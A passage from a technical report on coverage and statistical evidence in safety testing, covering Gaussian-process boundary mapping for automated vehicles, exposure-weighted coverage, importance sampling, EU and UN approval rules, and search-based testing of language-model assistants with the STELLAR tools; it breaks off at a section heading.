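Tu and colleagues use $\beta = 0.5$, which selects D, the scenario closest to the limit. A weight of 2 would select C. The score is positive exactly where the confidence is below $\Phi(\beta)$, which is 69% for $\beta = 0.5$. This is close to the 70% threshold in their main experiment, so the rule chooses each test from the region that GUARD would otherwise report as unknown.

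Engineers had already used Gaussian processes to look for this boundary, for example in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Others use them to find the most critical scenarios, as in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025). Further testing around a predicted gap of 0.1 m can help find those scenarios, but it adds little to GUARD's map once the model confidently predicts that the car fails there, because a more severe failure wouldn't change the map.

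Tu and colleagues also tried three worst-case rules inside GUARD. Coverage was 90.7% to 91.8%, compared with 94.3% for Straddle, and the maps identified 49% to 52% of the failing space, compared with 59%. Tu and colleagues suggest the differences were modest because the failure regions were so small that even severe failures were close to the boundary. A worst-case search can apparently produce a useful map if a model fills in the space between its tests.

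### Similar coverage, different knowledge

The main experiment used ten logical scenarios, including cut-ins, a braking vehicle ahead, lane changes and merging from a slip road. Each scenario had five parameters. Tu and colleagues ran 1,000 tests per scenario with every method and repeated each campaign five times.

| Method | Coverage | Failing space identified | Predicted passes that really fail |
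|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |
| 2-way testing | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| 3-way testing | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |

GUARD and 2-way testing differ by only two percentage points in coverage, but their predictions for the failing space are very different. Based on the published averages, GUARD wrongly predicts a pass for about 25% of that space and reports another 16% as unknown. For 2-way testing, the figures are about 74% and 1%. Coverage doesn't reflect these errors because it measures how much of the space has a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

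In this experiment, 2-way testing makes errors because it applies the outcome of each test to every scenario that shares two parameter values with the tested scenario. With 30 intervals per parameter, that is about 1% of the space. If the car passes at a certain speed and distance, the method predicts that it will pass there whatever the other three parameters are.

Tests pass in most of the space, so a method can also look accurate without finding any failures. The published figures imply that tests fail in roughly a fifth of the space, so a program that predicted "pass" everywhere would have 100% coverage and be right about 80% of the time.

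HiddenGems also uses a Gaussian process to look for the boundary, but it predicts outcomes for cells. Its developers had divided each of two parameters into 33 intervals. With five parameters, that would give 39 million cells, and the method has to evaluate its model in every cell before each test. Tu and colleagues therefore used six intervals per parameter, which made the cells coarse. The cell-based methods performed well with one or two parameters, where fine cells were practical.

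As the number of tests rose from 200 to 1,000, the cell-based methods gained coverage, but their accuracy improved slowly or not at all. A tester who tracked only coverage would have overestimated the methods' progress.

Even GUARD's map misses about 41% of the failing space. It is also a map of predictions, so an engineer who wants to study an actual failure still has to run a scenario from the fail region.

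### Raising coverage without running a test

The confidence threshold affects coverage as much as the tests do. Scenarios A to D have confidences of 97.7%, 84.1%, 72.6% and 63.1%. If they stand for equal parts of a space, the same tests give these figures:

| Confidence threshold | Covered scenarios | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | 25% |
| 80% | A, B | 50% |
| 70% | A, B, C | 75% |
| 60% | A, B, C, D | 100% |

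At a threshold of 50%, coverage is always 100%, even before the first test, because every scenario is at least 50% likely to pass or at least 50% likely to fail. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a coverage figure of this kind.

Tu and colleagues set the threshold to 70% for the comparison above. Their figure of 94.3% therefore includes scenarios where the prediction has, by the model's own estimate, almost a 30% chance of being wrong. They present the threshold as a way to trade coverage against accuracy. This is reasonable if testers fix the threshold in advance, because choosing it afterwards would let them reach almost any coverage target.

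A low threshold can also count scenarios far from any test as covered, because the prediction there returns to the model's default, which is a gap of 0 m in the published formulas. If the default uncertainty is 1.5 m, such a scenario has a predicted 75% chance of failing and counts as covered at a threshold of 70%. A different default could make it count as a pass.

The model's settings have a similar effect. When Tu and colleagues replaced their correlation function with one that assumes smoother outcomes, coverage rose from 94.3% to 96.8% with the same number of tests. The share of the failing space that the map identified rose slightly, to 62.6%, but the share of predicted passes that really fail rose from 5.9% to 7.8%. They kept the original function because false passes are the more dangerous error.

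High coverage also doesn't mean that the car is safe. Tu and colleagues compared their driving software with a more aggressive version. GUARD predicted passes in 69.8% of the space and failures in 18.5% for the original, and 66.9% and 24.0% for the aggressive version. The aggressive version has higher coverage, 90.9% against 88.3%, because GUARD confidently predicts failure in more of the space. Together, the two maps show where the aggressive version fails and the original passes. In one scenario from that area, the aggressive version collided as it changed lanes beside merging traffic.

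### Smoothness, settings and ground truth

A Gaussian process works best if a small change in the scenario causes a small change in the result. But driving decisions can cause sudden changes. At a certain distance, a car may switch from waiting for a merging vehicle to going first, and the gap may drop from 4 m to 0.5 m. The model predicts a gradual change instead of this sudden drop. It may also miss a narrow strip of failures between two passing tests.

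The uncertainty may not reveal such errors. The formula for $\sigma$ contains the positions of the tests but not their results, so a surprising result can make the model less certain nearby only if the settings are refitted, and GUARD applies the same settings to the whole space.

The most important of these settings is the length scale, which determines how quickly correlation fades along each parameter. Under GUARD's correlation function, two scenarios that differ by one length scale in a single parameter have a correlation of 0.48. If they differ by one length scale in all five, the correlation is $0.48^5$, or less than 0.03. A thousand tests can therefore cover a five-dimensional space only if results change slowly along most parameters. If the fitted length scales are too long, the model will make confident predictions for scenarios on which its tests provide little information.

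One fixed length scale can't suit every parameter either, because a speed might range from 20 to 30 m/s and a road's curvature from −0.002 to 0.002. When Tu and colleagues left out both the rescaling and the fitting of the settings, coverage fell to 0.04%.

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) criticises the habit of using such models in safety testing without questioning their predictions. It compared Gaussian processes with three other kinds of model and found that the choice of tests affected accuracy more than the type of model did.

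A tester can check the predictions by running random scenarios from the pass region. By the same calculation as for the surgical robot, 299 passes without a failure give 95% confidence that less than 1% of the region fails. This check doesn't rely on smoothness, but it needs extra tests that weren't used to train the model.

The experiment probably favours GUARD. Running enough simulations to know the true outcome everywhere would have taken too long, so Tu and colleagues ran simulations on a fine grid and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. They then scored each map against this reconstruction at 20,000 random points. Interpolation removes any failure region that fits between the grid points and turns sudden jumps into slopes, which suits GUARD because it assumes that outcomes vary smoothly.

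The comparison with other methods also covers only one motion planner, and other driving software may fail in less regular patterns. The published version of GUARD can't handle parameters such as the type of vehicle, or pass criteria that combine several measures.

### Part-X: classifying whole boxes

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, fit many local Gaussian processes instead of a single global one, so that a sudden jump in one place doesn't distort the model elsewhere. Their algorithm predicts robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a requirement, so the limit between pass and fail is zero. It starts with the whole space as one box:

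1. Run some tests spread over the box, then ten more where the model expects the best chance of finding a lower robustness.
2. Compute a cautious range for the robustness at many points in the box, about two standard deviations either side of the prediction.
3. If the whole range is above zero at all these points, classify the box as satisfying. If it is below zero at all of them, classify the box as violating.
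4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along a random axis and repeat the process for each half.

Boxes that become too small to cut stay undecided. Part-X keeps running some tests in classified boxes and reopens a box if new results cast doubt on its label.

This is stricter than GUARD's rule, because one uncertain point can keep an entire box from being classified. Pedrielli and colleagues show the effect on three mathematical functions, each with two inputs, using 5,000 tests per run.

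| Function | Failing area, from random sampling | Violating and undecided boxes | Point-by-point prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock | 1.63 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Goldstein-Price | 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Himmelblau | 17.0 | 32.0 | 17.7 |

The boxes overstate the true area by up to a factor of four. The point-by-point predictions, which resemble GUARD's, are much closer to it. But these functions are smooth formulas, which are easier to predict than a car in traffic.

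Part-X also comes with a bound on the error. With probability at least $1 - \alpha_j$, the share of a box with the wrong label is at most

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{1}{\alpha_j} + 2\ln n + 1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests in the box and $p$ is a probability that comes from the model. For $p = 0.5$ and $\alpha_j = 0.05$, the bound is 14% after 100 tests and 1.9% after 1,000. The guarantee for the whole space multiplies one minus this value over all classified boxes. With ten boxes of 100 tests each, the product is only 22%, so the guarantee is weak unless every box contains many tests.

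The bound also rests on strong assumptions, so its "probabilistic guarantee" depends on the model being right. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the correct settings of each Gaussian process are known, but Part-X estimates them from its own tests. They also assume that the first tests in a box produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check in which the model predicts the results of some tests from the others. Finally, the bound describes randomly drawn tests, while Part-X picks many of its tests where its model predicts failures.

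Part-X did well at finding rare failures. Pedrielli and colleagues tested software that pulls an F-16 fighter jet out of a dive before it hits the ground, varying the initial roll, pitch and yaw. The failure region is larger when the aircraft starts lower. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with 5,000 tests per run, and compared the results with those from a total of 250,000 random tests.

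| Starting altitude | Part-X runs with a failure | Random runs with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 2,338.0 ft | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Here, guided search clearly overtakes random testing as failures become rarer. The parking failures were too common to test this. At 2,338.5 ft, neither method found a failure, but Part-X still estimated a tiny failing volume, with a confidence interval that included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call such results inconclusive and leave the engineer to accept the risk or run more tests in the suspicious boxes. At 2,400 ft, the estimate was exactly zero.

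### Using predictions to direct stronger checks

Some newer methods use the predicted map to decide where to test and calculate their safety claim separately. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the Straddle rule, mixed with some random tests, to find a region where failures seem likely. It then draws many tests from that region and some from the whole space, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

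Suppose the suspected region fills 1% of the space and receives half of the draws, with the other half spread over the whole space. A failure inside the region then has a weight of about 0.02, and a failure outside it has a weight of 2, about a hundred times as much. A poor map therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate still counts every failure the tests find.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the statistical claim with a proof. A Gaussian process learns from 1,000 simulated runs and predicts which cells of the space are safe. A verifier then computes a region that contains every possible path from a cell and checks it against the requirement. Each check takes a lot of computation, so the method starts with cells that are both large and likely to be certified. Errors in the Gaussian process waste time but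 can't make an unsafe cell count as safe. However, the proof applies to a learned model of the system, and the real system may behave differently.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) also relies on similarity between scenarios. It assumes that a car that passes one test will, with high probability, pass others in a surrounding neighbourhood, which is larger where the risk is lower. The method then calculates how many tests the car must pass to certify a chosen proportion of situations. It skips cases that need little or no action from the car and cases where a collision is unavoidable. As with GUARD, the certified proportion is only as reliable as the assumption about neighbouring scenarios.

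It can be hard to tell whether a method has found the boundary. *ROBOGATE* (2026) ran 10,000 evenly spread tests on a robot arm and then 10,000 near the predicted boundary between success and failure. The success rate rose from 33.3% to 63.9%, which the paper presents as confirmation that the second set lies in the transition zone. But a mixture of very easy and impossible tasks could have the same success rate. A better check would be to test whether small changes to those tasks often reverse the outcome.

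Predicting the whole space becomes less realistic as the number of parameters grows. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses driving scenarios described by 384 numbers. It defines coverage by clusters of similar scenarios and favours candidates that lie between clusters or far from all of them. Of these, it runs the ones in which the system seems likely to fail.

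GUARD estimates which scenarios will fail by combining a model of the expensive target system with results from a cheaper substitute, such as a simulator in place of a real robot. Suppose that, for a few scenarios, the model predicts an average risk of 0.5 and the simulator gives 0.4. If many more simulated scenarios nearby average 0.6, the sample was probably too mild. With a correction factor of 0.5, the estimate rises by half the difference between the two simulator averages, from 0.5 to 0.6. The factor depends on how closely the two systems agree, so a misleading simulator has little influence.

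Across driving, a robot arm and a walking robot, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods with the same number of target tests. Its failures were also the most varied, according to a measure based on the distances between them. Unlike GUARD, it doesn't estimate the share of the space in which the system would pass.

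## Traffic data and vehicle approval: weighting coverage by real-world frequency

GUARD's coverage figure weights every part of the scenario space equally, however rarely it occurs in traffic. In the simulated drives of Schallau and colleagues, testing the 15 most common classes would cover 9% of the observed classes but about 75% of the driving. Before maximising coverage, a tester therefore has to decide whether to weight classes equally or by how often they occur.

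### Counting types, encounters or harm

Suppose a tester divides driving into types of scenario and gives type $i$ a weight $w_i$. Coverage is the weight of the tested types as a share of the total:

$$C_w(T) = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ tested}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If every weight is 1, all types count equally. If $w_i$ is the exposure $p_i$, the share of real encounters that belong to type $i$, coverage counts encounters. The tester can also multiply exposure by severity, the harm to expect if the car handles the situation wrongly. Here is a made-up example with four types:

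| Type | Share of encounters | Deaths per 1,000 mishandled encounters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 70% | 1 | 0.700 |
| Another car cuts in | 20% | 1 | 0.200 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 9.9% | 2 | 0.198 |
| A wrong-way driver approaches | 0.1% | 900 | 0.900 |

A test set that leaves out the wrong-way driver has 75% coverage with equal weights and 99.9% with exposure weights. The missing 0.1% matters because a fleet with a million encounters a day would meet a thousand wrong-way drivers a day. Multiplying the exposure weights by severity lowers coverage to 55%.

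Some rare cases get little weight even when severity is included. If wrong-way drivers made up one encounter in 100,000, their product would fall to 0.009, and leaving them out would lower coverage by less than one percentage point. A tester who wants a particular case in the test set has to require it separately. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection holds for all three versions, but a greedy tester using exposure weights would select the wrong-way driver last.

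Engineers often have only rough weights for how frequently situations occur. De Gelder and colleagues describe the exposure classes of ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics. Class E4 contains situations that occur on almost every drive, and each class below it, down to E1, contains situations about ten times rarer. A tester who used these classes as weights would give an E4 situation about a thousand times the weight of an E1 situation. Severity needs its own measure, because a conflict can be urgent but harmless, like a slow bump in a car park. De Gelder and colleagues therefore separate measures of urgency, such as time to collision, from measures of the outcome, such as impact speed.

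### Which weighting removes more risk?

A fault that almost never causes a failure in traffic isn't worth much testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many faults like these improves safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

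They define the probability that a car fails in a randomly chosen encounter as

$$\theta = \sum_i p_i\,\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure in type $i$. Exposure-weighted coverage uses the $p_i$ but not the $\theta_i$. That is why the remaining risk can be unknown even at 100% coverage.

Zhao and colleagues also compare drawing tests by real-world frequency with giving each type the same number of tests. They assume that the car has one fault, that engineers remove it completely once a test triggers it, and that the repair causes no new faults. If the fault makes the car fail in a share $q$ of encounters, the expected failure rate after $t$ tests drawn by frequency is $q(1-q)^t$. With $t_i$ tests of type $i$, it is

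$$q \prod_i (1 - d_i)^{t_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the chance that a test of type $i$ triggers the fault.

The following figures come from applying their formulas to 100 types and 1,000 tests. The fault affects only one type and causes a failure in 5% of encounters with it.

| Exposure of the affected type | Failure rate before testing | Chance of finding the fault: by frequency | Chance: equal numbers | Expected rate afterwards: by frequency | Expected rate: equal numbers |
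|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 5% | 40% | 0.0048% | 0.0030% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 99% | 40% | 0.0033% | 0.30% |

Giving every type the same number of tests works better for types that make up less than 1% of encounters, because they then get more tests than they would if tests were allocated by frequency in traffic. But missing a fault in a common type does much more harm overall. If a fault were equally likely to affect either type in the table, equal numbers would be the better choice only if a failure in the rare type were about 170 times as harmful as one in the common type, which could be true of wrong-way drivers.

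### How much traffic is enough?

Exposure weights come from recorded traffic, and recordings cover short distances compared with the average distance between dangerous events. One data set that de Gelder and colleagues mention contains 6,000 km of public-road driving. A scenario type that occurs on average once per 100,000 km has only a 6% chance of appearing in it.

The frequency of concrete scenarios is even harder to estimate. Any exact combination of continuous parameter values has zero probability, so engineers estimate a probability density over the parameters. With many parameters, this takes a lot of data, and researchers often assume that the parameters are independent. Suppose it rains in 10% of encounters with pedestrians, and the pedestrian runs in 2%. If rain and running were independent, the pedestrian would be running in the rain in 0.2% of encounters. But if half of the runners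 are running because of the rain, the true figure is at least 1%.

Hauer and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked when recorded traffic can be expected to contain every type of scenario. They treated this as the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets with a random coupon in each and wants the complete set. With 100 equally likely types, the first observation is always new. Once 99 types have appeared, only one observation in 100 shows the missing type, so it takes 100 more on average. Adding up all the waits gives

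$$100\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{99} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) \approx 519.$$

The first 50 types take 69 observations on average, and the last one takes 100. After 519 observations, there is still a 42% chance that some type is missing, and it takes about 750 to be 95% confident that none is. If one type makes up only one encounter in 100,000, seeing every type takes at least 100,000 observations on average, and 95% confidence of seeing that rare type takes about 300,000.

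The calculation assumes independent observations, correct classification, and a known number of types with known probabilities. The last assumption is a problem because testers who ask whether any types are missing usually don't have a complete list. They can still use the same reasoning if they choose the rarest frequency $p$ that they care about. At most $1/p$ types can have frequency $p$ or higher, and each stays unseen through $n$ observations with probability at most $e^{-np}$. The chance of missing any of them is therefore at most $e^{-np}/p$. For $p = 1/1{,}000$, about 9,900 observations bring this bound below 5%, however many types exist.

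The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs neither a list of types nor their probabilities. It estimates the share of future encounters that will belong to unseen types as

$$\hat M = \frac{n_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $n_1$ the number of types that appeared exactly once. If 12 types appeared once in 1,000 observations, about 1.2% of encounters belong to types that nobody has recorded. To see why, take one observation out and ask whether its type appears among the other 999. The answer is no for exactly 12 of the 1,000 observations, so a new observation should be of an unseen type about 1.2% of the time.

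The recorded types therefore have an exposure-weighted coverage of about 98.8%. This figure is rough because it depends on only 12 cases. Treating 12 as a Poisson count gives a range of about 0.6% to 2.1% for the unseen share. The estimate also can't show how many types make up that share or how dangerous they are.

Good–Turing assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same traffic that the car will meet later. An estimate based on recordings made in July does not account for snow. If a program cuts every encounter into two segments and counts both as the same type, no type appears exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero even though no new traffic has been observed. The estimate also depends on how finely the types are defined. If every observation is its own type, the estimate is that 100% of future encounters will be new.

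### The most likely failure

A probability distribution over scenarios can also guide a search for failures. Suppose four scenario types have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. The car fails in the last two, and the tester has tested only the first three. Exposure-weighted coverage is 99%, because it adds up the probabilities of all tested types, whether or not the car failed. The most likely failure has a probability of 9%, and the total probability of failure, including the untested type, is 10%.

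Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, p(x) \quad \text{such that the car fails in } x.$$

Falsification accepts any failure, including one that requires a pedestrian to move in a way that hardly anyone does. Adaptive stress testing favours failures that are plausible in traffic. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes how it builds a scenario step by step:

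1. From the current state of the simulation, the algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading.
2. It receives a reward equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
3. The simulation moves on by one time step, and the process repeats until the car fails or time runs out.
4. If the car hasn't failed by then, the algorithm pays a large penalty.

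Over many runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances bring a high total reward. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a failing run is the logarithm of that run's probability. A collision that requires three sensor errors, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of −6.9. A collision that requires one error with a probability of 0.01% and two ordinary readings, each with a probability of 90%, has a reward of −9.4, so the first collision scores higher. Without the penalty, three ordinary readings and no collision would score −0.3, higher than either collision, so the penalty has to be large.

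This is still a search for a single scenario, even though it uses exposure. The most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. For example, if it has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 other failures each have a probability of one in two million, the others have a combined probability of 0.5%. Repeated searches may keep returning the same failure unless the tester adds a reward for coverage or novelty.

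### The total probability of failure

Importance sampling, the weighted sampling described earlier for checking predicted maps, estimates the total. If the tests come from a distribution $q$ instead of the real-world distribution $p$, the estimate is

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the car fails in } x_i].$$

Suppose the car fails in one encounter out of 100,000. With tests drawn by real-world frequency, a million runs would produce about ten failures, and the estimated failure rate would typically be off by around 30%. If $q$ makes every failing scenario 1,000 times as common, 10,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.001 / 10{,}000$, or one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 10%. Tests drawn by real-world frequency would need about ten million runs to reach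 the same precision.

The best $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to their real-world probability, but constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability. A poor $q$ can be worse than none. Suppose a second failure region is as likely as the first in traffic, but $q$ makes it 100 times rarer. Ten thousand runs would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be half the true value with no sign that anything was wrong. If one run did hit it, that run's weight of 100 would push the estimate to about 500 times the true value. One remedy the survey lists is combining importance sampling with ordinary random tests.

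Importance sampling estimates the failure rate by concentrating tests where failures are likely, so a good estimate may come with low coverage. Conversely, ten thousand well-spread tests may cover the space thoroughly but produce no failures, leaving only a rough upper bound on the failure rate. Both methods depend on $p$ if coverage is weighted by exposure. If $p$ is too low for scenarios in which children run into the road, more simulation won't correct the error.

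### What is reasonably foreseeable?

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, but it doesn't specify how frequent a situation must be to count as reasonably foreseeable. De Gelder and colleagues describe a proposal by Nakamura and colleagues (2022) to define the term numerically. Nakamura and colleagues fit a distribution to each parameter of a scenario such as a cut-in, and count every value in the range that contains 99% of the distribution as reasonably foreseeable.

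If walking speeds followed a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, the middle 99% would run from 0.76 to 2.04 m/s, which would exclude a child running at 3 m/s. The tester also has to decide which end of the distribution to cut. In a cut-in, only short gaps are dangerous, so removing 1% from the short end excludes twice as many dangerous cases as removing 0.5% from each end.

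The 99% applies to one parameter at a time. If the parameters are independent, as Nakamura and colleagues assume, the ranges for three parameters together contain 97% of scenarios, and those for ten contain 90%. A later proposal estimates the joint distribution without assuming independence. Another uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating the tails of distributions from the most extreme observations.

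Even a range that covers 99% of complete scenarios would leave out many events. If a car meets one cut-in per hour, it meets one from the excluded 1% every 100 hours on average. A manufacturer aiming for at most one death per ten million hours would miss that target if more than one in 100,000 of these excluded cut-ins were fatal. A 99% range may be a fair way to decide which collisions a car must always avoid, but it doesn't show that the other 1% is safe to ignore.

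### The European Union's approval rules

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what the authority checks. Its many exact numbers describe individual scenarios. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h (1.39 m/s). The pedestrian example in this report uses speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s, and the fastest 40% of that range exceeds this limit. If a faster pedestrian makes a collision unavoidable, the vehicle may switch to reducing the impact, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

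For cut-ins, the rules draw a line through the scenario space. If $v$ is the speed at which the vehicle is closing in on the other road user, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\beta$ is its maximum braking of 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it takes to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full braking. At 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds. (Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers may brake less hard and have longer limits.) This is a test oracle for the whole logical scenario. It shows where the vehicle has to pass, but not how many points on that side of the line someone has to test.

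Manufacturers must add their own scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. The European Commission wants the parameter values in critical scenarios to cover everything reasonably foreseeable, not only the values in existing databases. This conflicts with interpreting "reasonably foreseeable" as 99% of the recorded data. The Commission's definition of critical scenarios also includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence".

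Three provisions deal with test coverage directly. The authority may assess results by setting minimum coverage thresholds for various metrics. It must check that the manufacturer's plans achieve "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. It also picks combinations of parameters for its own tests, which must provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences". None of these provisions gives a number or defines how to measure coverage, so the authority must judge what is enough.

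Under the regulation, manufacturers must show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Common situations dominate the overall risk, so a car that handled everything well except wrong-way drivers might meet the overall requirement but not the one for each scenario.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking and left the provisions on coverage unchanged. A parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anyone or anything in its path. One test places the smallest road user the system can detect at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The authority sets the criteria for passing.

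*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) has an addendum on testing and the operational design domain. Such guidance can help authorities apply the rules consistently, but it can't introduce a binding coverage figure, because DG GROW, the Commission department for industry, states that the document neither adds nor changes requirements.

### The UN rules and ISO 34505

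The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed regulation, lists simulation, track tests, real-world tests and monitoring of vehicles already on the road as sources of that evidence.

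When the drafts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the draft's approach with a single performance threshold. The draft emphasises an argument that covers the relevant situations rather than reaching a given percentage. Guidance may clarify what counts as enough evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently.

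China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that China's planned national standard follows the UN regulation but adds standardised test scenarios. Fixed scenarios make results easier to compare, but manufacturers can tune their systems to them.

ISO 34505:2025 is a technical standard for evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases. Its scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, includes the frequency, criticality and complexity of scenarios, coverage of requirements and of the operational domain, and ways to optimise a prioritised set of tests. The standard gives engineers a shared procedure for many of the choices in this section, but its published scope does not mention a minimum percentage that a vehicle must reach.

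### A target for deaths instead of coverage

A footnote in the EU regulation gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative risk target, though manufacturers may use other measures. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, showing that a system meets this target with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion km at an average of 50 km/h. Manufacturers therefore have to combine scenario tests, simulation and argument.

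Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's approach does not resolve the uncertainty during approval but continues to adjust the technology and the rules after the vehicles are on the road, which makes the public part of an experiment. The EU's scheme for small series supports this concern, because it allows only up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

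## Language-model applications: covering kinds of failure

Driving scenarios can be compared along ready-made axes such as speed and distance, but there are no such axes for the requests that people type or speak to a program built on a language model. "Find me a cafe" and "I'm dying for a coffee" mean much the same thing, but there is no obvious way to measure how far apart they are. Many different replies to a request would also be acceptable, so the test oracle is often another language model.

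Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, turned such requests into a search problem. The same four researchers then made the variety of failures an objective in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They ran over a million tests on five systems:

| Case study | What the system should do | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | Respond safely to malicious requests | A language model on its own |
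| NaviQA | Recommend a place that fits the driver's wishes | An open-source assistant and one from BMW |
| CarQA | Set the windows, lights, heating and fan as asked | An open-source assistant and a BMW prototype |

They tried six language models in SafeQA and three in each of the other systems, which makes 18 configurations.

### From a list of features to a request

STELLAR describes a request by its content (type of venue, cuisine, rating), its style (slang, politeness) and its perturbations (missing words, fillers such as "uh"). It then works as follows:

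1. Pick a value for every feature, such as a bar, Italian, rated 4, polite, no perturbation.
2. Drop values that don't fit together, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.
3. Have a language model write the request: "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
4. Send it to the system under test and score the response.
5. Combine and alter the most promising feature lists with NSGA-II, the genetic algorithm from the parking experiment. An Italian restaurant and a German bar can become a German restaurant and an Italian bar.

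The 13 features of NaviQA allow 11.7 million combinations, and a run has time for about 900 tests. The search chooses among these combinations, but the system under test receives only the generated text, which may not match the chosen features. Two experts who checked 50 generated navigation requests judged 93.5% of them valid.

ASTRAL, an older tool, tries to cover the feature combinations directly and does not use the results of earlier tests. In the STELLAR experiments, it found more failures than random search and combinatorial testing on only two of six models. STELLAR searches for bad responses instead. On average, it found 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods, but its tests concentrated on the feature combinations where failures were common.

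### Rewarding distance from known failures

The successor keeps an archive $A$ of failing requests and adds a fitness function that rewards distance from it. A small language model converts each request $x$ into an embedding $e(x)$, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the distance can be written as

$$\mathrm{dist}(A, x) = \min_{t \in A}\bigl(1 - \cos(e(t), e(x))\bigr).$$

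If a new request has a similarity of 0.9 to one archived failure and 0.5 to another, its distance is 0.1, because only the nearest failure counts. A failing request enters the archive only if its distance is more than 0.2.

NSGA-II now balances response quality against this distance, so it can keep a request that the system handled well just because it is unlike any known failure. This helps the search leave crowded regions, but it also uses up tests in regions where failures may be scarce.

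As in the parking experiment, the uniform variant, STELLAR-D, replaces some of the worst tests in each generation with random ones. The greedy variant, STELLAR-DS, draws a batch of candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to the share of failure kinds found, because the researchers define the kinds only after all the searches have finished.

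### Fewer failures, more variety

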